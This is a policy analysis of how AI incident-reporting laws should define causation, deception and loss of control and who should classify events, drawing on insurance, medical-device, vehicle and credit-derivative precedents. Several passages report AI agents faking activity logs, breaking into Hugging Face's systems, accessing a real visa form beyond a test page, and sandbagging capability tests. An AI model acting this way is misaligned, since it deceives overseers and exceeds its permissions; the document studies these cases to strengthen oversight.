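A harm threshold works only if the definition also connects the harm to an AI system, and that connection is often easier to dispute than the harm itself. A death is a matter of record, but several people, other software and the AI system may all have contributed to it, and each responsible party would rather blame another.

Suppose a hospital's records system lists a 150-pound patient's weight as 150 kilograms. An AI tool that recommends doses uses that weight and suggests 150 milligrams of a blood thinner, at one milligram per kilogram. She weighs about 68 kilograms, so the dose is more than twice what it should be. A busy doctor approves it, and she bleeds to death. She would probably have lived if the record had been right, if the tool had flagged the weight, or if the doctor had noticed that it didn't match the patient. The tool's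 developer can truthfully blame the record and the doctor, and the hospital can truthfully blame the tool.

### Four causal wordings

The wording of the causal link determines how large a part the AI system must have played in the harm and how sure someone must be of that. "Caused" is demanding in both respects. English judges deciding insurance claims look for the "proximate" cause. The 2025 judgment on the stranded Russian aircraft, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, quotes a textbook that describes this as the "dominant effective or operative cause". A developer that must report harm its tool "caused" can admit that the tool was one cause and still deny that it was the dominant one.

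California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one to which a frontier model would "materially contribute", so the model doesn't have to be the main cause. But the law does not define "materially", so a developer will read it as "substantially" and the state will read it as "more than trivially".

The EU AI Act's phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" covers harm caused through someone else's decision, as in the Commission's example of a doctor who relies on an AI system's misreading of an image. The phrase does not lower the standard of proof, because "leads to" still means that the system actually led to the harm. Article 73 partly compensates by requiring a report once a causal link is reasonably likely.

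"May have caused or contributed" is weaker in both respects. It comes from the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules on medical devices. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report once it has information from any source that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a similar malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm.

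The definition in *21 CFR Part 803* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) covers any death or serious injury in which a device "was or may have been a factor". The listed examples of how a device can be a factor end with "user error" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2002), so a defence like Amazon's, that its outage was "user error, not AI", would not excuse a device manufacturer from reporting. Hospitals also have a duty to report (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), so a manufacturer that doesn't report an incident has to consider that the hospital may. The rules also make reporting less risky, because a report is "not necessarily an admission" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

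Even so, manufacturers often overlook the word "contributed", an FDA official named Kapsch told the trade magazine MD+DI. The magazine gives the example of a device that fails as soon as staff unpack it and is never used on the patient. The device may still have contributed to harm if the patient suffers because a clinician lost time looking for a replacement. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, also advises hospitals that an event can be reportable even if the device was "merely" a factor.

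The table applies each phrase to the overdose, leaving aside the other conditions in each law.

| Wording | Developer's best argument | Best reply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Caused" | The record was wrong and a doctor approved the dose | Doctors nearly always approve what the tool recommends | Probably not reportable, unless approval was a formality |
| "Materially contributed" | The tool only did a multiplication, as a calculator would have | The hospital bought the tool to prevent dosing errors, and it raised no alert | Arguable |
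| "Directly or indirectly leads to" | The doctor would have ordered the same dose from the same record | The doctor in fact relied on the tool | Probably reportable |
| "May have caused or contributed" | The patient might have bled anyway | The dose may still have been a factor | Reportable |

If the definition uses "caused", whether an incident is reportable could depend on the hospital's logs of how often doctors change the tool's recommendations. In the aircraft case, Mr Justice Butcher used a test from the UK Supreme Court, under which a proximate cause is one that makes the loss inevitable "in the ordinary course of events", if not in all conceivable circumstances. If doctors approve 98% of the tool's recommendations unchanged, a wrong recommendation will ordinarily become a wrong dose, and the tool starts to look like the dominant cause. If they change 40% of them, the doctor starts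 to look like the dominant cause instead.

The argument that the doctor would have made the same mistake anyway is harder to answer. Butcher called it very rare for two causes to operate independently when either alone would have produced the loss. This may be common with AI tools, because the tool and its user often work from the same faulty record. A drafter can deal with this by stating that an AI system's contribution counts even if a person or another system would have produced the same result.

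### How courts have sorted mixed causes

American insurers have tried to address the problem of mixed causes in their contracts. Many homeowners' policies cover wind damage but exclude flood damage, and a hurricane can cause both. Insurers therefore added clauses excluding any loss from flooding, even if something else contributed to it "concurrently or in any sequence". In *Leonard v. Nationwide* (2007), a case about damage from Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit enforced a similar clause. It held that the policy covered only damage "caused exclusively by wind", so the insurer owed nothing for damage that wind and water had caused together.

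In 2009 Mississippi's Supreme Court took a much narrower view in another Katrina case. Margaret and Magruder Corban lived several hundred feet from the shore and claimed losses of about $1.6 million. Their insurer, USAA, had paid them about $434,000, most of it under a separate flood policy. Its engineers blamed flooding for all the damage to the ground-floor living area, while the Corbans' experts said the wind had destroyed the house before the water arrived. The trial judge thought the clause excluded only the water damage, but she followed the Fifth Circuit because no other appeals court had ruled on it.

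In *Margaret Corban v. United Services Automobile Association*, Justice Randolph (2009) wrote for the Supreme Court that a loss occurs when the property is damaged. If wind wrecks a roof at noon, the owner's right to payment exists from noon, and a flood at three o'clock cannot remove it. The court read "concurrently" to cover only wind and water acting together at the same time. It found that "in any sequence" conflicted with other parts of the policy, such as the option to pay for restoring property to its condition just before the loss, and resolved the ambiguity in favour of the homeowners.

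The insurers disagreed about what such a clause meant. USAA accepted that if rain came through a broken roof and soaked a carpet, it would owe the cost of cleaning the carpet even if the sea later destroyed it. Nationwide, which took part in the case as an outside party, objected that USAA would be paying to clean a carpet that no longer existed.

The Mississippi ruling displaced the federal one because state law governs insurance contracts, as Insurance Journal (2009) explained. In *Reginald Edwin Bossier v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company*, another Katrina case, a federal trial judge read the Mississippi ruling as rejecting the Fifth Circuit's principal conclusions. The broad exclusion still applies where wind and water cause damage together and inseparably. Otherwise someone has to determine what damage each caused, a question the insurers had written the clause to avoid. The state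 court sent the Corbans' case back for a trial on it.

An AI exclusion with the same wording would probably lead to the same dispute. Suppose a hacker corrupts half of a company's database on Monday, and on Tuesday the company's AI agent deletes the whole database while trying to repair it. An insurer relying on "in any sequence" would treat the whole loss as an AI loss. Under the reasoning in the Corban case, the insurer would still have to pay for Monday's damage.

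The phrase may work better in an incident statute, because no rule requires a court to read a statute against its drafter and a reporting duty doesn't take away a payment someone has already earned. The drafter could write that an event counts "regardless of any other contributing cause, including a person's approval of the system's output". In the overdose case, this would stop the developer from relying on the doctor's signature.

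In the Russian aircraft case, the insurers disagreed about whether the planes stayed because the airlines wanted them or because the government ordered it. Butcher found that eight airlines had seen possible advantages in returning at least some planes, and that none had clearly decided to keep its planes for good before the export ban of 10 March 2022. After that, obeying the ban became every airline's main reason for not returning them. Because of this finding, AerCap, the largest lessor, recovered just over $1 billion under its war-risks cover instead of the roughly $2 billion it had sought under its all-risks cover, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost* (2026).

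Butcher also observed that if a contract combines broad cover with a precisely defined exception, and the excepted event played a significant part in a loss, it may be natural to regard that event as the proximate cause. The parties must have thought the event important enough to name. By the same reasoning, an agent that disables an alarm is more likely to count as the cause of what follows if the definition names disabling an alarm than if it only mentions "AI".

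The war-risks insurers also argued that a government cannot "restrain" a plane unless the airline wants to give it back. Butcher rejected this, holding that a restraint depends on what happens to the aircraft, not on the wishes of whoever is using it. But he still had to consider the airlines' motives when deciding what had caused the loss. A drafter who removes a state of mind from the trigger can therefore reintroduce it by adding "that results in" a particular harm.

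### The 30-second rule for vehicle crashes

The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), avoids most of these questions because its reporting rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether the automation was to blame. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report certain crashes if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

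The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least in some conditions, from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must stay attentive. The thresholds are these:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
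| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the vehicle crashed alone or struck another vehicle or object | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The 30-second window in NHTSA's order prevents a carmaker from using the excuse that the system had handed control back to the driver two seconds before the impact. An attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement, even if the car rejected it. The deadline runs from when the company receives notice, which includes a media report or a customer's complaint, even if the company hasn't verified it. An AI provider in the EU can try to argue that it isn't aware of a serious incident until it accepts that its system was involved, but a carmaker can't use that argument under the order. The order also treats a prototype as an automated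 driving system if it is meant to become one. A similar clause in an AI law would prevent a developer from arguing that a model under test is not yet a "system".

One part of the order still depends on causation. A car that touches nothing counts as involved in a crash if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's collision, for example by braking suddenly. Since an allegation is enough, the company can't avoid reporting the crash by disputing the allegation.

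The 2025 amendment, which took effect on 16 June, kept the 30-second rule but relaxed other requirements, including extending the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. In a 2026 filing reproduced on omb.report, NHTSA told the White House budget office that it wanted to reduce the burden and concentrate on safety-critical information. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* recalled speculation that the new administration would repeal the order altogether. An article reposted on thevergetoday.pages.dev cites a Reuters report that President Trump's transition team had considered scrapping the order as a favour to Tesla, whose driver-assistance systems are in millions of cars. A company that dislikes a plainly factual threshold, such as the 30-second rule, has more reason to lobby for a change than to argue about its meaning.

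Disputes about NHTSA's data concern what people can conclude from the reports. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details, so the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes. Readers can also infer little about safety from the counts unless they know how far each company's vehicles drove. A robotaxi that another driver hits from behind at a red light can appear in the data alongside one that ran the light. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. An outsider would most need these items to judge whether the automation was at fault.

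The reports have still been useful because they gave NHTSA the facts before it argued with companies about the consequences. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that NHTSA had used the reports to encourage several voluntary recalls, although companies disputed whether the recall rules applied to prototypes they were testing themselves.

A hospital could have a similar rule that makes a death reportable if an AI tool displayed a recommendation in the patient's record during the previous 24 hours. The rule would cover the overdose, whatever the doctor would have done without the tool. But automation is switched on in only a small share of crashes, while an AI tool may soon be involved in almost every patient's care. A hospital that has 1,000 deaths a year and uses the tool for 90% of its patients would file about 900 reports, and the tool would have contributed to perhaps nine of those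 deaths. The hospital would file fewer reports if the rule added a second observable condition, such as an order that matched the tool's recommendation and exceeded the normal maximum dose for the patient's true weight. This would catch the overdose but miss a drug that was wrong for the patient at a normal dose.

### Replacing "deception" and "loss of control"

Some definitions depend on the model's internal state as well as on what it caused. In ordinary usage, deceiving people means intending them to believe something false. A developer accused of failing to report "deceptive techniques" under SB 53 can argue that its model has no intentions, or that a false log entry was an ordinary model error. California would have to infer intent from the model's output, and experts would disagree about whether that is possible. Cyber insurers face a similar difficulty when they must prove that a government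 directed an attack, but governments at least have officials who give orders.

A definition could avoid this problem by following Butcher's approach to "restraint", which is to define the conduct and ignore the wishes behind it. For deception, it could cover a model that alters or disables a log or monitor without authorisation, or that writes an account of its own actions that a separate log contradicts. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked activity logs, and this conduct would qualify without anyone having to decide what the agents intended.

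This wording would miss some of the most worrying deception. A model that deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous capabilities would leave only a low score, and one that misled its developer with true but selective statements would leave no contradiction. The wording would also cover innocent errors, such as a coding agent reporting that it passed a test it never ran, and a developer might see thousands of these in a week. The drafter could limit the clause to false accounts of permissions, monitoring or access to outside systems, but it would then miss some dangerous falsehoods.

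"Loss of control" has a similar weakness. OpenAI could argue that it never lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it could have shut them down at any time. The state could answer that being able to shut them down did not amount to control, since nobody did so for two and a half days. It is much easier to establish whether the agents entered computers that OpenAI had not authorised them to enter.

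| Term | Conduct that logs can show | What the rewrite misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive techniques" | The model altered or disabled a log or monitor, or gave an account of its access that a separate log contradicts | Deliberate underperformance; misleading statements that are true | Honest mistakes in a model's reports |
| "Loss of control" | The agent used a system, account or data without authorisation, or kept acting more than 60 seconds after a stop command | Harm done entirely within the agent's permissions | An agent that opens the wrong shared folder |
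| "Without meaningful human oversight" | No person approved the action before the agent took it | Approval given without reading | Routine automated actions |

The third rewrite fails in the overdose case, because a doctor did approve the dose. A drafter could require a minimum reading time, but staff would learn to wait a few seconds before clicking.

The word "authorisation" needs the most care. If a developer lets its agent use "any resource needed", almost nothing the agent does will count as unauthorised. The definition could require the operator to list the permitted systems before a run begins. It could then treat the use of any other system as unauthorised and disregard entries as broad as "the internet". If the list for Anthropic's form-filling test had contained only the practice page, the model's first visit to the real visa form would have been unauthorised access. However, an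 agent with permission to send email could send the police a false tip without breaching the list, so the definition also needs a trigger for harm to outsiders.

These rewrites depend on records that the agent cannot change. An agent that can edit its own logs can also delete the evidence that it edited them. The definition should therefore refer to logs kept outside the agent's reach, and allow the authority to use the records of anyone the agent affected. For instance, before Hugging Face knew that the intruders were OpenAI's agents, it could establish which datasets they had accessed.

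## Choosing who classifies the event

Even when a definition covers only conduct recorded in logs, someone must decide whether that conduct meets the definition. The AI incident laws give that job first to the company that had the incident. Lawmakers could instead give it to an official or a standing panel, or they could use an outside trigger, which is a label that someone with no stake in the dispute assigns for other reasons.

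The company can classify an event fastest, because it holds the logs and its engineers can often tell within hours what an agent did. But it also faces the legal consequences of the label, so whoever classifies the event usually answers to someone who would prefer not to report it. If the company wrongly classifies an event as not reportable, a regulator can correct this only if it learns of the event some other way, as California did when it investigated OpenAI.

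### The Treasury Secretary and the Boston bombing

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the federal government to sharing the losses from very large attacks. The programme applies only to events that the Treasury Secretary certifies as acts of terrorism.

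The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Process for Certifying an “Act of Terrorism”* (2015) lists the conditions for certification. The act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (or to certain American aircraft, ships or missions), and be part of an effort to coerce the population or the government. The Treasury Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and may not certify an event unless property and casualty insurance losses exceed $5 million. The Treasury Secretary cannot delegate the decision, and no court can review it.

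Certification affects who bears a loss even when the government pays nothing. Federal payments start only once insured losses pass $200 million, but many commercial policies define terrorism by reference to certification. If the Secretary certifies a $10 million attack, a business that bought terrorism cover can claim, but one that declined it may have an ordinary policy that excludes the loss. Neither the businesses nor their insurers can appeal the Secretary's decision.

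In April 2013 two bombs at the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured hundreds. The Treasury looked into the bombing but never announced a review. Seventeen months after the bombing, a spokesperson said that the Secretary "has not determined that there has been an 'act of terrorism'", as Insurance Journal's *Boston Bombing Lesson* (2015) reported. This could mean either that the Secretary had decided not to certify the bombing or that he had made no decision.

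The explanation was that losses on the types of insurance TRIA covers came to only $2.1 million, less than half the threshold, according to GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency. In Treasury & Risk's *What Is Terrorism* (2014), an executive at the insurance broker Marsh said that insurers had paid $23 million for health care after the bombing and only $2.5 million for property. TRIA does not cover health insurance, so the bombing probably missed a low threshold because most of its cost didn't count. SB 53's harm thresholds have a similar weakness, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

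Insurers and trade groups told GAO that they had not known whether the bombing went uncertified because of the amount of loss or because of the bombers' motive. The confusion hurt policyholders. WGBH reported that one Boston business owner with terrorism cover had a $9,000 claim denied because the bombing had not been certified, and that he then cancelled the cover.

The Secretary also depends on insurers for the loss figures, and certification can change what those insurers owe. The Treasury's 2015 report points out that TRIA does not define "losses". If insurers have paid $3 million and set aside another $3 million for expected claims, the event is above the threshold only if the money set aside counts as a loss.

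The law sets no deadline for certifying an event. When the Treasury asked for comments in 2015, seven of the nine respondents favoured a time limit, with suggestions ranging from less than 30 days to 90 days. The Treasury refused, arguing that the Secretary might have to wait for a criminal investigation. It later promised to publish a notice within 30 days of starting a review, but the Secretary chooses when to start. As of early 2020, the Treasury had certified no events in more than 17 years.

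In Britain, the Treasury has 21 days to decide once the body that runs the scheme asks for a formal review. The limit was 10 days until 2015, when the government extended it to give the police more time. The important difference from the American rule is that someone other than the deciding official triggers the deadline. Under the American rule, an official who delays faces few consequences while policyholders go unpaid, as they could if a government stayed silent under the 2021 Lloyd's cyber clause.

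*APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization* (Recamara, 2026) describes a House bill that would tighten the certification deadlines and extend the programme to 2034. The Senate passed its own extension on 28 September 2026, and the two versions differed on key thresholds, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026).

### The weather service and Superstorm Sandy

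Many American coastal homeowners pay a higher deductible, the part of a loss they bear themselves, when a hurricane causes the damage. An ordinary deductible is typically $500 or $1,000. A hurricane deductible is usually 1% to 5% of the home's value, or up to $20,000 on a $400,000 house, according to Claims Journal's *Governors Warn Insurers Not to Charge Hurricane Deductibles* (2012).

On 29 October 2012, shortly before Sandy came ashore in New Jersey, the National Weather Service reclassified it from a hurricane to a "post-tropical cyclone". The forecasters had no stake in any insurance claim, and they decided before anyone could have added up the losses. They relied on the government's own observations, so neither insurers nor homeowners could have supplied slanted evidence.

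The label was hard to manipulate, but it suited the deductible's purpose poorly. Insurers use these deductibles to keep cover affordable on coasts where one storm can damage thousands of homes, as Sandy did. "Post-tropical" describes a storm's structure, not its strength, and forecasters use it when a storm no longer draws its energy mainly from warm water. The National Hurricane Center later put Sandy's winds at landfall at about 80 miles an hour, above the 74 mile-an-hour threshold for a hurricane. Even professionals misread the change. *Wind deductibles and Hurricane Sandy* (2012), from the actuarial firm Milliman, described the storm as having diminished to "merely" a tropical storm.

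State officials quickly relied on the new label. New Jersey's insurance commissioner told insurers the next day that the trigger was not met. Insurance Journal reported that ten states and jurisdictions in the Northeast eventually declared that hurricane deductibles did not apply. Some also relied on the absence of hurricane warnings and sustained hurricane-strength winds in their states. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said that his regulators would monitor how insurers handled claims.

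The governors' legal power was doubtful, since insurance contracts usually contain their own weather wording, which a governor cannot necessarily change by decree. Insurance Journal's *Controversy Over Deductibles May Just Be Beginning* (2012) quoted a consumer advocate, Robert Hunter, who thought insurers might reply, "we don't care what you call it". In the end Robert Hartwig, the head of an industry institute, said that insurers would comply but that the cost would show up in prices. The Weather Service had already made the governors' demand much easier to meet when it stopped calling Sandy a hurricane. If it had kept the hurricane label, the governors would have faced the same angry homeowners, but the contracts would have favored the insurers. An outside trigger protects the label from pressure, but officials can still put pressure on the insurers who apply it.

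An outside classifier can also change the criteria for a label for its own reasons. As Sandy approached, forecasters did not issue hurricane warnings for the Northeast, partly because they expected the storm to become post-tropical. In 2013 the Weather Service changed its rules to allow hurricane warnings for post-tropical storms. The change made sense for public safety, but it also meant that any deductible that depended on a hurricane warning could apply to more storms, without the agreement of insurers or homeowners.

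AI has no equivalent of the Weather Service, which has its own instruments. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent escaped a test has to ask the developer for its logs. The closest thing to an outside trigger is an affected company's report of an intrusion, which the developer cannot easily prevent, but this works only when the agent reaches someone who notices the intrusion.

### The committees that decide when a borrower has defaulted

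A credit default swap is a contract that pays its buyer if a named borrower suffers a "credit event", such as missing a payment. Thousands of contracts may depend on the same borrower, so the market needs a single decision on whether a credit event has occurred. Since 2009, regional panels called the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees have made that decision. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, is their non-voting secretary. ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2025), argues in *Strengthening DC Governance* that clearing houses could not handle the contracts without a single determination.

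Each committee had 15 voting firms in 2016, ten from banks that deal in the swaps and five from investors such as hedge funds (ISDA, 2016). A decision that involves interpreting the contract needs 12 votes (ISDA, 2012), so the ten dealers need the support of at least two investors, and any four members can block a decision. If neither answer gets 12 votes, the question goes to outside reviewers. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* described this happening when a committee could not agree whether government action against the Portuguese bank Novo Banco was a credit event.

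The members are not neutral, since a bank that votes on whether a borrower has defaulted may gain or lose money on its own swaps depending on the answer. The committees manage this by including firms with different positions, requiring a large majority, and publishing each firm's vote. They also rely mostly on public information and on what market participants send them, so no single party controls the evidence.

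Greece was the hardest political test. In early 2012 it was asking private bondholders to exchange their bonds for new ones worth much less. European officials had long wanted the exchange to be voluntary, because the swaps treated a restructuring as a credit event only if it bound all holders of the debt. In late February Greece passed a law that let it force the exchange on holders who refused. On 1 March the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that no credit event had happened yet, and people who thought Greece had plainly defaulted complained. On 9 March Greece announced it would use the law, and the committee ruled unanimously the same day that a credit event had occurred.

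Both rulings fit the contract's wording, since nothing had yet bound the reluctant bondholders on 1 March. An auction then valued the bonds at 21.5% of face value, so sellers of protection paid 78.5 cents on the dollar, or about $2.5 billion on a net $3.2 billion of swaps. The amount depended partly on luck, because Greece had already replaced most of the old bonds and the auction priced the new ones, which happened to trade at a level that roughly matched the old bondholders' losses. ISDA rewrote that part of the contract in 2014.

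No voting rule could fix the weakness exposed by the case of Hovnanian, an American housebuilder, which is that a company can default on purpose. In late 2017 GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, offered Hovnanian cheap loans. GSO had also bought credit default swaps, which would pay out if Hovnanian defaulted. As part of the deal, Hovnanian agreed to skip an interest payment it could easily afford, on bonds held by one of its own subsidiaries. It also issued new low-interest bonds, which would trade cheaply and so increase the payout on the swaps.

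Hovnanian skipped the payment in May 2018. At about $1.04 million, it was just above the $1 million minimum at which a missed payment normally counts. Solus, a hedge fund that had sold protection, had already sued, and a federal judge had refused to block the deal. Staff at the American derivatives regulator warned that an engineered default might be market manipulation. GSO and Solus settled at the end of May, and Hovnanian paid before its grace period expired, so the committee never had to rule. If it had, the wording would have given it little reason to decide that the missed payment didn't count.

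ISDA's 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement changed the wording so that a missed payment does not count if it neither results from nor results in a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. It also limits the extra payout from bonds issued at a deep discount. The change closes the Hovnanian route, but it lets a seller of protection dispute why the borrower missed a payment, when previously the committee only had to confirm from the record that the payment was missed. That argument will fail in most real defaults, because a company that cannot pay its debts is in worse condition.

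An AI company could exploit a trigger in the same way, by controlling the facts it depends on. Suppose a law defines loss of control as an agent that keeps acting for more than 60 seconds after a stop command. A developer that sees an agent misbehaving could avoid the trigger by never sending the command. A panel that interpreted the definition honestly would have to conclude that no loss of control had occurred, so the drafter needs a second trigger, such as unauthorised access, that does not depend on what the developer chooses to do.

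The committees have come under pressure to become more independent. ISDA (2024) published an outside review of their governance and membership, which did not examine whether past decisions were right. A later consultation found broad support for adding up to three independent members (BCG Expand, *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation*, 2024). In July 2025 the committees voted to create a governance committee.

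### Who declares artificial general intelligence

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights only to technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft's licences would then end, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains.

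The board therefore controlled both the evidence and the decision, and OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI. A 2023 agreement reportedly protected Microsoft by adding that AGI would be reached only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The profit test was harder to dispute than "most economically valuable work", but it measured investors' returns and only indirectly what the systems could do. It could still be disputed, because judging the "ability to generate" profits requires a forecast.

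In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The share was reportedly about 20%, so on revenue of $20 billion a year the panel's decision would have determined which company received about $4 billion a year. Yet Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use.

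The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. That suited the contract, because the danger was that OpenAI would declare too early. In incident reporting, the danger is that a company will not report an incident, and a panel that could act only after a report would never review it.

The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but it was no longer exclusive. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) concluded that the clause was dead, and the panel appears never to have ruled on anything. After seven years of changing the definition and who would apply it, the companies replaced the label with dates. Drafters of private contracts should consider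 this option first, since a fixed date or sum leaves much less to dispute. An incident law cannot replace its label with a date, because the authority needs to know that something has happened.

### Company first, regulator second

| Who classifies | Who holds the evidence | Where the pressure comes from | How fast a decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporting company | The company | Its own managers, lawyers and investors | Within hours, if it wants one |
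| An official, as under TRIA | Insurers and investigators | Politicians and affected businesses, with no court review | No limit in the US; 21 days from a formal request in Britain |
| An outside trigger, as for hurricane deductibles | The outsider | Very little on the label; more on those who apply it | Before landfall, in Sandy's case |
| A standing panel, as for credit default swaps | Mostly the public and market participants | Members' own financial positions | The same day for Greece; longer if outsiders review it |

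The company has to make the first classification in an incident report, because nobody else can make it in time. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, an official or a panel would have known that somebody had attacked the platform, but not that OpenAI's agents had done it. The Greek committee could rule in a day because Greece had publicly announced the decisive fact, but an AI developer's decisive facts are usually on its own servers.

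But the company's classification should be provisional. The regulator should be able to move an event into a higher or lower category, and to classify one that the company never reported. Without the second power, a company could avoid review by not filing, and the regulator would be in the same position as the AGI panel. To use either power, the regulator needs reports from outsiders such as Hugging Face and access to the logs. An outsider's complaint could open a review automatically, just as a request starts the clock in Britain's terrorism scheme.

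A company's first label may influence the regulator too much, particularly if the regulator has few staff. To reduce this influence, the form can first ask which systems the agent reached, whether anyone had authorised it, whether any log was altered, and who outside the company was affected, and only then ask for a label. SB 53 does the reverse by requiring a developer to explain why its event qualifies, so a developer that thinks its event does not qualify files no form. Even a small office could read ten or so notices a week and form its own view of each.

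A regulator may want to avoid an investigation or please a large local employer, so courts should be able to review its classification, which they cannot do with the Treasury Secretary's. The regulator should also publish its reasons, with company names and security details removed. Cal OES did not publish such reasons for the Hugging Face break-in. Published reasons would gradually give terms like "loss of control" a settled meaning, as insurance cases did for "war".

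A standing panel could help with the few events whose classification depends on a new question of interpretation. It can take weeks to decide without harm, as long as the company has already sent the facts. Copying ISDA's membership would be a mistake, because banks on a swaps committee may gain or lose from a default, so their interests partly offset one another, while AI developers nearly all gain from a narrow definition. A panel of developers would lean toward that definition even if every member voted honestly. They might also be reluctant to judge a competitor that would soon be judging them. The panel would need members who gain from wide reporting, such as the platforms that agents attack and insurers that want data on losses, along with independent engineers.

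The regulator's label should not automatically decide private payments. After the Boston bombing, a decision about a federal programme determined whether a shop's $9,000 claim was valid, although the Treasury was not ruling on that claim. If insurance policies pay out or supply contracts end whenever a regulator calls an event a critical safety incident, companies will spend far more on fighting the classification, and the official will face pressure from parties with no interest in safety. The law could make a classification binding in private disputes only if the contract expressly adopts it. Insurers and customers could still use the underlying facts, which are usually more useful to them than the label.

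## Setting presumptions, deadlines and penalties against relabelling

A regulator with the power to overrule a company's label still has to learn of the event, and the company decides whether to file anything. As before, F is the penalty for not reporting and q is the chance that the regulator finds out. Let R be what a report costs the company in legal work, bad publicity and the lawsuits it may prompt. If the event plainly fits the definition, a company that cares only about money will report when

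qF > R.

California's maximum F is $1 million per violation. If q is 20% and R is $500,000, the expected penalty is $200,000, so the company saves $300,000 by staying silent. It would report only if q were above 50%. If R is more than $1 million, staying silent is cheaper even when the penalty is certain. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | q | F | R | Gain from reporting |
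|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 20% | $1 million | $500,000 | −$300,000 |
| Better detection | 60% | $1 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Higher penalty | 20% | $5 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cheaper reporting | 20% | $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |

When it is doubtful whether the label applies, the expected penalty for not reporting falls to q(1 − p)F, where p is again the chance that the company's reading wins. A company with a plausible argument about the definition therefore has less to lose by not reporting.

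Outsiders already account for some of q. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that OpenAI and other AI firms disclosed a series of agent breakouts after July 2026, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Employees can also raise q, and SB 53 protects certain staff who warn of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But this protection also depends on the definitions. If a harmless escape is not reportable, a developer that hides it has not broken the reporting rule, and an employee who exposes it has a weaker claim to protection.

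A company can also lower q by never creating a record that looks like an incident. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, many companies gather "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without calling them harms or incidents. The practice may be innocent, since engineers need bug reports whatever the law requires. But a regulator who asks for a company's incident log will not receive its bug tracker. A reporting law should therefore define the records it covers by their content.

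### Presuming that an event is reportable

American health privacy law is a clear example of a regulator changing a definition because companies could too easily avoid it. In 2009 Congress required hospitals, health insurers and similar organisations to notify patients when someone improperly obtained their records. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the privacy law known as HIPAA, at first counted an event as a breach only if it posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to the patient. Organisations judged that risk themselves, so if a thief took an unencrypted laptop, the hospital could decide that he wanted the hardware and not the records.

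Several members of Congress objected that the statute contained no harm threshold. In January 2013 HHS replaced the test. Any improper use or disclosure of unsecured health information now counts as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a low probability that someone compromised the information. It has to consider at least four factors:

- what kind of information was involved, and how easily someone could identify the patients
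- who obtained or used it
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk, for example by getting the records back

HHS explained that some organisations had read the 2009 wording as setting a much higher bar for notification than HHS intended. It also wanted more objective factors, because two hospitals could honestly disagree about whether an embarrassing disclosure was a "significant" harm. It did not require notice of every lapse. For example, a hospital that faxes test results to the wrong clinic can still conclude that it need not notify the patient if the clinic, which has its own duty of confidentiality, destroyed the fax.

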